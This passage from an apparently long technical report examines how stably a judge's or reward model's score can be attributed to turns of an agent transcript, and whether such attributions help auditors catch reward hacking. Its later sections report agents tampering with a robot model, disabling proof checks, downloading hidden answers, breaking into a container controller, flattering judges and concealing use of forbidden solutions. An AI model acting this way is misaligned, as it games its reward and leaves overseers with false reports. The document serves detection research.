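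The overlap between the two top-five lists is more useful to that auditor, but it has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists of five share 2.5 turns on average in a 10-turn run and 0.125 turns in a 200-turn run. Average scores cannot replace this comparison. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how researchers score explanations of a model's internal features, found that mean scores barely changed between text collections, even though the sets of top-scoring features sometimes overlapped hardly more than random sets would.

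A third measure is the sum error, the difference between the total of the shares and the gap they should explain. As with the completeness check for integrated gradients, a correct total is little evidence that the ranking is correct.

A stable method can also be wrong. For example, ranking turns by their position in the transcript gives the same answer every time but doesn't explain the score. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious case from a comparison of language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. Average attention to each sentence was very similar across open models, with a median r² of 0.904 (r² is the share of the variation in one set of values that a straight-line fit to another accounts for). But attention accounted for only about 0.2 percent of the variation in the effects of deleting the sentences.

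### Noise in the judge's scores

A judge that samples its answer can give the same transcript a different score each time. Let s be the standard deviation of those scores. To estimate a turn's effect, an auditor scores the full transcript k times, scores the version without the turn k times, and subtracts one average from the other. Each average has a variance of s²/k, and the variances of independent errors add, so the standard error of the effect is

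SE = √(s²/k + s²/k) = s √(2/k)

Suppose there are 6 points to explain, as in the four-turn run, and n turns contribute equally, so that each has an effect of 6/n. For a standard error half as large as the effect, the auditor needs s√(2/k) = 3/n, which gives

k = 2s²n² / 9

With s = 0.5, this is n²/18. The table shows the results, rounded up. The total assumes that the auditor reuses the scorings of the full transcript for every turn.

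| Turns | Effect of each turn | Scorings of each version | Total scorings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 66 |
| 28 | 0.21 | 44 | 1,276 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 556 | about 56,000 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 2,223 | about 447,000 |

When the number of turns doubles, distinguishing a typical effect from zero takes four times as many scorings of each version and about eight times as many in total. If the text also doubles in length, the judge processes about sixteen times as many tokens. The extra scorings still can't produce a meaningful ranking, because all the turns in this example are equally important and any order among them is noise.

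A value of 0.5 for s is realistic on a 10-point scale. Yagubyan (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026) had two small OpenAI models score each of 58 answers 50 times. The scores had standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9 for the two sets of answers, and about 45 percent of the variance was noise from the judges. If those standard deviations describe all the individual scores, s was between 0.4 and 0.6. The answers were short and averaged more than 9 points, which left little room for higher scores, so noise could be larger on a mediocre transcript.

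Judges of agents' work are noisy too. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) ran the same judge twice on agent-generated skills. The rank correlation between the two runs was 0.76 for executability and 0.61 for safety, although the safety scores moved by only 0.10 on average. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), rescoring an agent's record changed a count of relevant items by a median of 1 with the same judge and 2 with a different judge model. Deleting a turn that contained one such item would also change the count by 1, so a single comparison could not separate the turn's effect from noise.

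When every turn's effect is estimated against the same scorings of the full transcript, any error in the full transcript's average shifts all the estimates by the same amount. Suppose an auditor scores each version of a 200-turn run 20 times, which gives the full transcript's average a standard error of 0.11 points. The shared error doesn't change the ranking of the turns, but the sum of their effects contains it 200 times. The sum therefore has a typical error of 22 points, when the gap it should explain is 6 points. The auditor can reduce this error by scoring the full transcript many more times than the altered versions.

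### Reducing the noise without more scorings

When a judge's answer probabilities are available, an auditor can use them instead of a sampled verdict. Chlenski and colleagues used the probabilities of "true" and "false", and the r² between repeated deletion measurements was at least 0.913. This method needs no extra scorings, but they had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families because their providers do not release the probabilities. If a judge writes out its reasons first, the probabilities also depend on which reasons it wrote in that run, so some of the noise remains.

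Another option is to make the judge deterministic. Yagubyan found that this reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it. A deterministic judge also creates a rounding problem if it gives whole-number scores. A turn worth 0.03 points will usually leave a score of 8 unchanged and occasionally tip it to 7. Repeating the test would give the same answer each time, either 0 or 1, and both are far from 0.03. Scalar reward models avoid this problem because they return unrounded numbers and don't sample, but their attributions can still be unstable for the other reasons in this section.

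Paired comparisons help when the same random error affects both versions. If the errors have correlation c, the standard error becomes s√(2(1 − c)/k), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of scorings needed. That correlation is hard to produce. Putting both versions in one prompt may make the judge apply the same standard to each, but it doubles the input, and Plan-RewardBench's judges did worse than chance on many of the longest two-transcript prompts. Yagubyan's judges also reversed their preference in 13.6 percent of repeated comparisons, and often chose a winner when the scores they gave separately hardly differed.

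### One important turn among 200

If one turn accounts for most of the score, its effect is easy to measure. With s = 0.5 and one scoring on each side, the standard error is 0.71 points, so an effect of 6 points is unmistakable. A turn with a moderate effect is harder to find, because any irrelevant turn could look important by chance.

Suppose one turn has a true effect of 1.5 points and the others have none. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of nine errors averages about 1.5 standard errors, or 1.05 points, so the important turn in a 10-turn transcript will usually rank first. The largest of 199 errors averages about 2.75 standard errors, or 1.9 points, so in a 200-turn transcript some irrelevant turn will usually rank above the important one, whose true effect is still 1.5 points.

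An auditor can deal with this in two stages. The auditor first scores each of the 200 shortened versions four times. These 800 scorings reduce the standard error to 0.35 points, which should put a turn worth 1.5 points among the top ten. The auditor then scores the ten corresponding versions another 50 times each, which reduces the standard error to 0.10. Including the full transcript, this takes about 1,350 scorings, compared with more than 10,000 for scoring every version 50 times. The final estimates should use only the new scorings, since turns often reach the top ten because their first estimates were too high. However, turns with small effects rarely reach the second stage.

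TracLLM would need similar care with a noisy judge, because it averages only the largest contributions. With sampled scores, that average would also favor measurements that noise happened to raise, which would inflate the estimates for irrelevant turns. Wang and colleagues, who designed TracLLM, avoided this problem in their main experiments by measuring the probability of a fixed answer, which doesn't require sampling scores.

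Chlenski and colleagues provide some evidence that effects are easier to recover when they are concentrated in one sentence. They used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence had the most influence on GPT-4o. The prediction was correct 82 percent of the time on the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, and 47 percent of the time on the rest. These rates measure agreement between two models, so the disagreements include real differences between the models as well as instability.

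### Sampling error and redundancy

Another source of error in Shapley estimates is that they usually rely on a random sample of orders or subsets. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of this sampling on a BERT model that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The model always gives the same output for the same text, so any difference between runs came from the sampling.

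The main tests used KernelSHAP, which works like LIME but weights the random subsets so that the coefficients approach Shapley values. Each setting was run on 500 reviews with five random seeds. The last row of the table shows the results of instead adding tokens one at a time in 25 random orders.

| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Shared tokens in the top five | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
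| 25 subsets | 0.04 | 0.43 | 2 |
| 200 subsets | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3 |
| 2,000 subsets | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 |
| 8,000 subsets | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 |
| 25 full orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 |

With 25 subsets, the two rankings were almost unrelated, yet the average squared difference between their shares rounded to 0.00. KernelSHAP also forces the shares to add up to the whole gap in every run, so an auditor who checked only the size of the differences or the sum would have missed the instability. Rank correlation and top-five overlap can also favor different settings. In the table, 8,000 subsets did better on one and 25 full orders did better on the other.

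Yang and colleagues also grouped the texts by length. Stability was already much worse at 20 tokens and generally kept falling as the texts grew longer, both for the reviews and for a second task, judging whether one sentence implies another. They suggest that single words and short phrases can decide the label, and that a fixed number of subsets covers a smaller share of the possible combinations in a longer text.

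This is the closest available test of how length affects stability. We found no experiment that measures this effect for a judge's or reward model's score on agents' transcripts. The texts were far shorter than a transcript, although attributing a transcript's score to whole turns may involve a similar number of units. A direct test could pad one transcript with harmless turns to several lengths and compare repeated attributions of the original turns at each length.

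Yang and colleagues trained a second model to predict Shapley values directly, which was about 60 times as fast as KernelSHAP with 200 subsets. The model always gives the same values for the same text, so there is no sampling noise, but any mistake it has learned also recurs every time. Training it required about 5,000 examples with known Shapley values, which would take a great deal of computation to produce for long transcripts.

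Redundant turns increase the sampling error. Suppose an agent runs the same tests ten times, and any one of the outputs is enough to earn 5 points. Each output has a Shapley value of 0.5, but in any one order, the first output gets all 5 points. An output's credit therefore has a standard deviation of 1.5 per order, three times its true value. With 20 sampled orders, about one of the ten outputs will get no credit. The estimates will rank identical outputs differently each time they are computed, even if the judge is perfectly consistent.

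An auditor can avoid this by treating the ten outputs as one unit, because their joint share is 5 points in every order. But redundant turns can be hard to recognize, since an agent may repeat the same evidence in different words.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a measure that gives a piece of context credit only for information that the rest of the context lacks:

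Δ_i = I(C_i; T | all other pieces)

Here C_i is the piece of context, T is the model's output, and I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much C_i adds to what the other pieces reveal about T. Sengupta and colleagues claim that adding a redundant piece leaves the scores of the original pieces unchanged, but their own result for exact copies contradicts this. A decisive test output that appears once gets a positive score, but if the agent repeats it word for word, both copies get zero because each supplies the same information. The measure therefore does not fix the weakness of leave-one-out.

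*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues more generally that when two features carry much the same information, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair) at once. In one demonstration, researchers made ten copies of a small language model with slightly different attention weights and ranked the words in ten sentences by the attention they received. The average rank correlation between copies was 0.637. Retraining a reward model might similarly reorder redundant turns even if its scores hardly changed. The practical answer is to give up completeness and report such turns as tied.

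### The choice of unit

The choice of unit (tokens, spans, turns or whole phases of a run) changes how many units there are, and so the size of the typical effect. Chlenski and colleagues tested this by deleting single words instead of sentences. The passage and instructions in each prompt had about 146 words but only about eight sentence-level segments. With single words, the median agreement between models on the effects of deletion fell from 0.451 to 0.168, while their agreement on the answers stayed at 0.72. The models mostly disagreed about which way deleting a word moved the answer. These results compare different models, so they do not show how much repeated measurements of one model would vary.

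Starting with coarser units is the remedy that needs the fewest scorings. If an auditor divides a 200-turn run into ten phases of 20 turns and the 6 points are evenly spread, six scorings per version are enough, or 66 in total. The auditor can then divide the phase with the largest effect into smaller pieces. This works well when one phase contains a decisive turn. But if every turn contributes 0.03 points, each turn within the chosen phase still needs more than 2,200 scorings, and the auditor should stop at the phase-level results, which are reliable.

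Larger units have drawbacks besides lost detail. Deleting 20 turns removes more context than deleting one, so the judge's score is more likely to change simply because context is missing. The result can also depend on where the boundaries between units fall. In some tests, Wang and colleagues split a planted instruction across two neighboring passages, so testing each passage separately may miss it. In a transcript, a boundary between a command and its output could have the same effect, so the auditor should check whether moving the boundaries by a turn or two changes the result.

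### The choice of baseline

Changing what replaces a deleted turn can change how the turns rank by attribution, even without random noise. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two common ways to define a missing feature. One fills the gap with content from a fixed reference or a general collection, regardless of the rest of the input, and the other averages over content that would be plausible given the rest. The two agree when the features are independent, which the turns of a transcript never are. If an auditor deletes a test result, a generic replacement might be an unrelated file listing, while a plausible one would usually be another test result.

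The size of the change to the input also affects the attributions. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) add random noise to a token's embedding instead of deleting it, and measure how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. They worry that too much noise produces an input unlike anything the model has learned to handle. Across six language models, changing only the rule for the amount of noise moved the method's average faithfulness score from 1.09 to 1.72, where 0 means no better than random. They therefore search, for each token, for the largest amount of noise that leaves the answer unchanged. The search takes ten steps per token and uses ten noise samples, so it would be slow on a transcript with tens of thousands of tokens.

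An auditor can repeat the attribution with two or three reasonable baselines, since no calculation can identify the right one, and report only the conclusions that hold for all of them. That doubles or triples the number of scorings. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. A report should also give an interval for each share, for example 0.4 points plus or minus 0.2, so that readers can see which turns have shares too uncertain to tell apart.

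### Noise along a gradient path

Integrated gradients need no sampled orders, but they add up gradients at many points between the baseline and the real input, and those gradients can be erratic. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) reports that in image classifiers, pixels unrelated to the predicted object had large gradients along the usual straight path. These errors tended to agree at neighboring points, so averaging didn't cancel them as it would random errors, and irrelevant pixels received substantial shares of the attribution.

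Kapishnikov and colleagues choose the path during the calculation. At each step, their method moves the 10 percent of features with the smallest gradients closer to their real values and leaves the more sensitive ones for later. This takes about as many gradient calculations as the standard method, but each step depends on the previous one, so the steps for one input can't run in parallel. The attributions still add up to the whole difference in score between the baseline and the real input. They tested the method only on images, and half-changed words may cause different problems from half-changed pixels.

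Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, keep the straight path but average over baselines located along it. They prove that, with evenly spread baselines, this is the same as multiplying each gradient by its distance along the path:

share_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ α ∇_i f(x(α)) dα

Gradients near the original baseline, where α is close to 0, have little weight. If the noise at each point is independent, the variance of a share falls to one third. Simulations with three simple functions and artificial noise confirmed this, but the independence assumption conflicts with what Kapishnikov and colleagues observed in real image models.

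The weighting reduces the signal as well as the variance. For a score that rises in a straight line, each share falls to half its usual size, but the standard deviation falls only to 58 percent of its usual value, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 13 percent worse. Lower variance is also of little use if the weighting changes what the shares measure. The shares no longer add up to the gap, and their order can change. In the smoothed version of the four-turn run, suppose that reading the code in T1 earned 2 points instead of 1. Ordinary integrated gradients would give T1 2 points and the test results in T3 2.5, but the weighted version gives them 1.00 and 0.83, so T1 moves ahead.

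Integrated gradients give too much credit to the first tokens of a text. This problem also arises near the baseline, so reducing the weight there might still help. Kamalov and colleagues did not test language models.

### Deletion tests that mislead

Researchers often test whether an attribution is faithful by deleting the parts it ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. A complementary test keeps those parts and deletes the rest, and if the attribution is faithful, the output should stay the same. Both tests have the same problems as deletion in general. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), for instance, replaced sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-ranked. Its method won all 40 of these comparisons, but all 40 used the same kind of replacement, and an end-of-sequence token is unusual in the middle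 of a prompt.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a more serious flaw in a popular version of the test. The test treats each token's importance score, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token. A method that gives high scores overall therefore keeps more of the text, so the output changes less, even if the method hasn't found the important words. The paper studies decoder-only models, which generate text one token at a time and include most current chatbots and judges.

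The effect was large enough to make random scores look good. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on movie reviews. A higher test score is supposed to mean a more faithful attribution. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Average words kept | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting each token in turn (Value Zeroing) | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
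| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Huang and Chan correct the test by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same average share of the text. For example, taking the square roots of 0.81 and 0.09 gives 0.9 and 0.3, which raises the average from 0.45 to 0.6 without changing the order of the scores. The researchers repeat the test for average shares from 5 to 95 percent. With this correction, random scores came last on the movie reviews for both models they tested.

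Even in the corrected results, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text. In the complementary test, which removes the important words, random scores had a better average than three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need a lot of context to do the task. No method was best on every test, and Grad-ELLM's advantage was mainly in the removal test.

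Ghasemi Madani and colleagues evaluated *Noiser* with the uncorrected test. *Noiser* averaged 1.81 on a set of factual sentences, while the best alternative averaged 0.59. Some of that lead could come from keeping more words, but the published scores do not show how much. Older comparisons that used the same test have the same problem.

An auditor can apply the correction to a transcript by always deleting the same amount. The auditor deletes the five turns an attribution picked out and scores what is left, then deletes five other turns of similar length and type from the original transcript and scores that version. Repeating the second step with many random sets shows how unusual the first result is. With s = 0.5, scoring the first version 50 times and the versions for 50 random sets once each gives a standard error of at least 0.10 points for the difference in mean score, and more if deleting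 different random sets has different effects. If deleting the five chosen turns does not lower the score more than deleting random ones, the auditor has no reason to trust the attribution's ranking, even if the method keeps producing it.

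## Whether explanations help auditors catch reward hacking

A run with hundreds of turns can take an auditor hours to read. Score attribution offers a shortcut, which is to read only the few turns that earned the score and check whether they contain honest work. For this to expose a hack, four things have to be true:

1. The hack is visible in the transcript.
2. The score depended on the hack.
3. The attribution recovers that dependence.
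4. The auditor recognizes the passage as a hack.

Auditors who read the whole transcript can catch a hack if it is visible and they recognize it. Attribution saves reading time but adds two more conditions, so it helps only if those conditions usually hold and auditors miss hacks mostly because they can't find the right passage. If each of the four conditions held in 80 percent of the runs where the ones before it held, all four would hold in only 41 percent of runs.

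### Whether the transcript shows the hack

A transcript contains the agent's commands, but it often leaves out which files the verifier read and where the reward came from. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap in 456 runs selected from more than 31,000 public ones. Three annotators reviewed each run, and 314 runs (69 percent) received a final label of hacking. Because the researchers selected the runs, this percentage does not estimate how often agents hack.

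In one case, the agent had to write a program that made a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The program included a function that rewrote the robot's physical model, reducing the masses of its parts almost to zero so that nearly any movement would pass. The agent never edited the model file itself; its program did so when the verifier ran it, after the transcript had ended. No turn therefore contains the tampering, but an auditor could still find the function by reading the code in the transcript.

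Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the task, transcript and outcome of 40 runs and asked whether each involved hacking. The model was right 36 percent of the time. It missed 65 percent of the hacked runs and flagged 62.5 percent of the honest ones. The researchers conclude that transcripts alone don't contain enough information for reliable detection.

Missing information can't fully explain that result, because at worst it should make the model no better than guessing. If a model flags runs at random, its miss and false-alarm rates add up to 100 percent on average, but here they add up to 127.5 percent. The model may have used a different definition of hacking from the annotators, who also counted failed attempts. Chance could also have contributed, since there were only 40 runs.

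The *BenchShield* system also records what happens outside the transcript, such as which files reach the verifier. In a test on 144 runs, it labeled 121 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and left 18 undecided. The published accuracy of 96 percent excludes the undecided runs. The researchers produced these runs by executing reference solutions, replaying known hacks, and guiding agents toward honest work. The runs are a different set from the 40 transcripts, so the difference between 96 and 36 percent doesn't measure how much the extra records help.

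Transcripts also differ in whether they include the agent's private reasoning, where it might admit to a hack. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by measuring AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hacked example a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| What the detector reads | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen 3.5 Flash | GPT-5 Nano |
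|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.779 | 0.977 | 0.816 |
| Transcript without reasoning | 0.849 | 0.950 | 0.816 |
| Reasoning only | 0.655 | 0.645 | 0.588 |

The figures for Qwen3.5-4B come from 4,988 examples and the others from a fixed set of 800, so only comparisons within a column are reliable. Removing the reasoning helped Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model, slightly hurt Qwen 3.5 Flash, and made no difference to GPT-5 Nano. All three did badly when given only the reasoning, so most of the usable evidence seems to be in what the agent did and what it wrote outside its reasoning.

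These examples are much easier to audit than a typical agent's run. Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, which is well under half the *Interlock* average. Even within that limit, the four strongest detectors that covered all the data were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of multi-turn tool use than on the rest. Those two datasets differ from the others in several ways besides length, so we can't attribute the drop to length alone.

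### Whether the score depended on the hack

An agent can hack without gaining any reward. In one *BenchShield* run, an agent that had to prove a theorem tried to tamper with cached files and gave up. It then disabled a check inside the proof it submitted, which earned the full reward. In another run, the agent found that the program controlling its container accepted commands without a password, and used that program to write an answer into a protected folder. The verifier rejected the answer and the reward was zero.

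An auditor would want to know about the abandoned tampering and the break-in, but a faithful attribution would rightly give them no credit because neither raised a score. According to Zheng and colleagues, the benchmarks' ordinary logs almost never establish whether an attempt affected the reward, so an auditor often can't check this even after finding the hack.

Another problem is that verifiers read only the final state, so their rewards don't reflect how an agent reached it. One task asked agents to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent found the hidden answers in a public repository, downloaded them, and converted them to the required format. Another worked the answer out from the supplied records. Both received full rewards. Measuring what the download contributed would require a re-run without access to the answers.

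A judge's score can depend on the transcript without depending on the hack, as in the four-turn run. A real judge may also score this way whenever a hack produces convincing evidence, because it awards points for the evidence.

The passage containing a hack is most likely to be the one that raises the score when the hack exploits the judge's preferences. For example, if the judge rewards self-praise, flattery or padding, the passages where the agent uses them also raise its score. Attribution should therefore be better at exposing attempts to persuade the judge than at exposing tampering with files, tests or data.

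### Whether the attribution recovers the dependence

Even a hack that raised the score can be hard to find. If an agent praises its own work in five turns when once would have been enough, leave-one-out misses all five because removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged. Shapley values split the credit among the five turns, and noise in the judge's scores can hide such small values.

Hacks that take several steps can also go undetected. Suppose an agent copies the test data, trains on it, and deletes the copy, and a judge gives the transcript a high score because of the resulting accuracy. Removing any one of the three steps from the transcript leaves the reported accuracy in place, so all three may get an attribution of zero. Rerunning the agent without the copying step could reveal that step's effect, but only if the agent didn't cheat in some other way the second time.

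### Whether the auditor recognizes the hack

In October 2026, Li and colleagues released HackBench, which measures how well language models find hacking commands without attributions. It contains 169 runs of agents working on 13 machine-learning research tasks, and every run includes at least one hack. The median run has 264 commands, one of which is a hack. The mean number of hacking commands is higher, at 7.8, because a few runs contain many, including one with 383.

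Natural hacks were hard to collect because agents rarely hacked when the instructions forbade it. Only 41 of the 169 runs contain natural hacks. For the other 128, the researchers had GLM-5.2 write a hack into the transcript of a real run and then revise any later outputs that the hack would have changed. Two other models checked the results, and people decided the cases where the two disagreed. The hacks range from fabricated result files to subtler violations, such as reporting the best version of a trained model when the task required the final one.

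Each model read a full transcript with numbered commands and listed the ones it considered hacks. F1 combines precision and recall for each run:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a run contains one hack and a model lists that command plus one that isn't a hack, its precision is 50 percent, its recall is 100 percent and its F1 is 67 percent. The table shows averages over all the runs.

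| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7 | 38.4 | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

The best model missed more than a quarter of the hacking commands in an average run, so an aid that directs attention to the right place could help considerably. Some of the misses probably occur because models recall the middle of long inputs poorly. In *BenchShield*, agents typically first tried to hack about 60 percent of the way through a run, after a period of legitimate work.

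But the low precision suggests that finding the passage is only part of the difficulty. A model that lists an innocent command has examined it and misclassified it, and attribution can't correct that error. To recognize that an agent reported the wrong version of a trained model, an auditor has to know which version the task required, and an attribution score doesn't provide that information.

HackBench contains no honest runs, so it can't show how often a model would raise a false alarm on one. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates for the natural hacks, so any hack the model overlooked is missing from that part of the benchmark. The injected hacks never ran and no verifier's reward depended on them, so the 128 runs that contain them can't test whether an attribution recovers a hack's effect on the original reward.

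### Telling a reward model what caused an answer

Few experiments measure whether a scorer or an auditor catches more cheating when given an explanation. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) came close in *Truthful or Fabricated?*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B mathematics problems and a "math book" containing the solutions, and told it not to use the solutions. It often used them anyway and did not mention them in its explanation.

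When a reward model picked the best of 16 answers to each problem, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 93.3 percent, but the share of answers that mentioned using the solutions fell from 2.2 to 1.2 percent. The reward model received only the text, so it favored correct answers with innocent explanations.

Ferreira and colleagues then gave the reward model causal evidence. They replaced the solution in the prompt with one from an unrelated problem and had Llama answer again. If the answer changed from right to wrong, they concluded that the original answer had depended on the solution. They added a sentence saying so to the original answer, then had the reward model score it.

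With the larger of two reward models, this closed 39 percent of the gap in accuracy between having the solution and not having it. In a second task, where the model was supposed to choose pronouns without relying on stereotypes about professions, it closed 65 percent of the gap. A looser rule, which added the admission whenever the two answers differed, closed only 9 percent of the gap in the first task and 25 percent in the second, so the results depended heavily on the quality of the causal test.

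The researchers also trained Llama on the reward models' preferences and counted explanations that hid the use of forbidden information. The causal evidence made these explanations less common in 14 of 16 comparisons. In the best case, their share fell from 26.0 to 11.1 percent. In one mathematics test, it fell from 39.0 to 34.3 percent, which was still higher than the 27.6 percent before training.

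This is good evidence that causal information can help a scorer catch a misleading explanation. But the method explained Llama's answer, while score attribution explains the reward model's score. The researchers also knew in advance which part of the prompt to test, and they gave the reward model a plain admission instead of a list of each passage's share of the score. An auditor of a long transcript would usually have to find the suspicious passage first and then work out what its share meant.

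### Reading the reward model's internal state

A reward model may contain information about a hack that its score doesn't reflect. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a small classifier, the Auditor, to find that information. The Auditor reads the reward model's hidden state just before the final calculation of the reward and estimates the probability that a response is genuine. A second model, the Hacker, learns to write responses that get high rewards and also fool the Auditor, so the Auditor has to keep improving.

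The researchers compared 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with rewards above 0.85.

| Method | Average for genuine responses | Average for exploits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Auditor reading the hidden state | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The reward's gap is tiny because the researchers included only responses with high rewards. The gaps also don't measure accuracy, since a detector that gives every genuine response 0.6 and every exploit 0.4 separates the two groups perfectly with a gap of only 0.2. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one might separate them better from the text alone.

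There is stronger evidence from training, where the researchers used the Auditor to reduce suspicious rewards:

adjusted reward = reward × Aᵞ

A is the Auditor's estimate that the response is genuine, and γ sets how severely the reward is reduced. With γ = 2 and the average estimates from the table, a genuine response keeps about 79 percent of its reward and an exploit keeps about 4 percent. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B on programming tasks, ordinary training led to cheating, such as hardcoding answers or manipulating tests, in 56.9 percent of responses. With the Auditor, the figure was 18.4 percent, and the share of problems solved on hidden tests rose from 37.1 to 38.4 percent.

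The Auditor may partly have learned to recognize the Hacker's style rather than the difference between honest work and exploitation, because its genuine training examples came from a dataset of preferred responses and its exploitative ones came from the Hacker. It also transferred poorly between programming exploits and the other two kinds in the study, flattery and excessive length, with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62.

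Beigi and colleagues worked with single responses, and their classifier, the Auditor, flags a whole response without identifying a passage. On a transcript of several hundred turns, a flag would warn whoever is reviewing it but not show them where to look. Running the classifier after each turn might narrow the search, but the hidden states in the middle of a transcript may not resemble those it was trained on.

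### Showing the auditor selected passages

An auditor can use an attribution to decide which passages to read first. *RH-Detect* includes a simple version of this, in which a model quotes the most suspicious passages of a transcript and a detector judges only those excerpts. The model chooses passages because they look suspicious, not because they raised a score, but the experiment still shows what happens when an auditor reads only selected passages.

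Selecting excerpts did not help. When each model chose its own excerpts, AUROC fell from 0.977 with the full transcript to 0.958 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, and from 0.816 to 0.788 for GPT-5 Nano. Poor selection made a good detector considerably worse, with Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC falling to 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano chose the excerpts.

These transcripts were short enough to read in full, so there was little to gain from selecting passages. Quan and colleagues cite earlier work by Arike and colleagues in which extracting passages first could work better than reading the full transcript. A poor selection is probably still a danger with long transcripts. An auditor can reduce that danger by using the shares only to decide the reading order, so that a passage containing a hack still gets read later even if its share is zero.

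### Comparing outputs across training

Reward hacking often develops during training, and an auditor can look for it in many outputs at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test in which the cause of the hacking is known. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B with the reward

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

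where b is 1 if the output has a certain feature, such as self-praise or particular words, and 0 otherwise. In six of eight training runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The researchers dated the start of the hacking by finding when the gap between the reward and the ordinary score widened and the feature became common in high-scoring outputs.

The Reward Hacking Detection Agent had to find when in training the reward hacking took hold, without seeing the bonus or the ordinary score. It received the total score, the judge's scoring guide, and outputs from different points in training. It compared early outputs with late ones, guessed what shortcut the model had found, counted how often the shortcut appeared, and then narrowed down the point.

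The best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 training steps. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by an average of 46 steps with the Opus model, mostly because it dated one case 180 steps too early. A simpler monitor, which judged each step separately, failed to detect the hacking in three of the six runs. When that monitor was also given the score, it still missed three runs, and its average error in the others rose from 72 to 100 steps.

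Wang and colleagues conclude that access to the score can't replace comparisons between training steps. A single output full of self-praise might just look odd, but the pattern becomes obvious as self-praise spreads during training. *RH-Detect* cites related work in which comparing groups of runs improved detection of hacks in coding environments.

The experiment suits explanations unusually well, because the score depends on the shortcut by design, the shortcut is visible in the text, and each run had only one planted bias. An agent that tampers with tests may leave no pattern in the wording of its outputs. Still, a developer who has many runs could look for features that grow more common as the reward rises, without dividing any single transcript's score among its parts.

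### How context affects an automated auditor

Extra material can change an auditor's results for reasons that have little to do with its content. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) found this with Petri, a tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and tries to provoke another, the target, into misbehaving. Three other models then rate the target's behavior from 1 to 10. The researchers tested four pairs of auditor and target on coding tasks.

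When the auditor received a real codebase to use as inspiration, the average rating for reward hacking fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pair and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairs were already near the bottom of the scale. When the auditor instead received transcripts of the target's earlier behavior on a related benchmark, the rating rose in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

The researchers had given the auditor the benchmark's abstract along with the transcripts, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase. The description of the behavior therefore seems to have mattered more than the transcripts of it. The increase from the transcripts also disappeared when the researchers framed the same behavior differently. Neither the abstract nor the transcripts consistently affected the other two behaviors the researchers tested.

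Petri's auditors provoke behavior rather than review finished transcripts, but the result is still a reason for caution in any test of explanations. An auditor who gets a report listing the most influential turns also gets hints about what to look for and encouragement to be suspicious. If auditors find more hacks with such a report, the attributions themselves may not be the reason.

### What the judge ignored

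Supporters of explanations can reasonably reply that T2's share of zero in the four-turn run is informative. It shows that the judge took off no points for an edit to the test file that was in its input, which the score of 8 alone could not show. An auditor who sees that zero has found a weakness in the judge that probably affects every other run in which an agent tampers with its tests.

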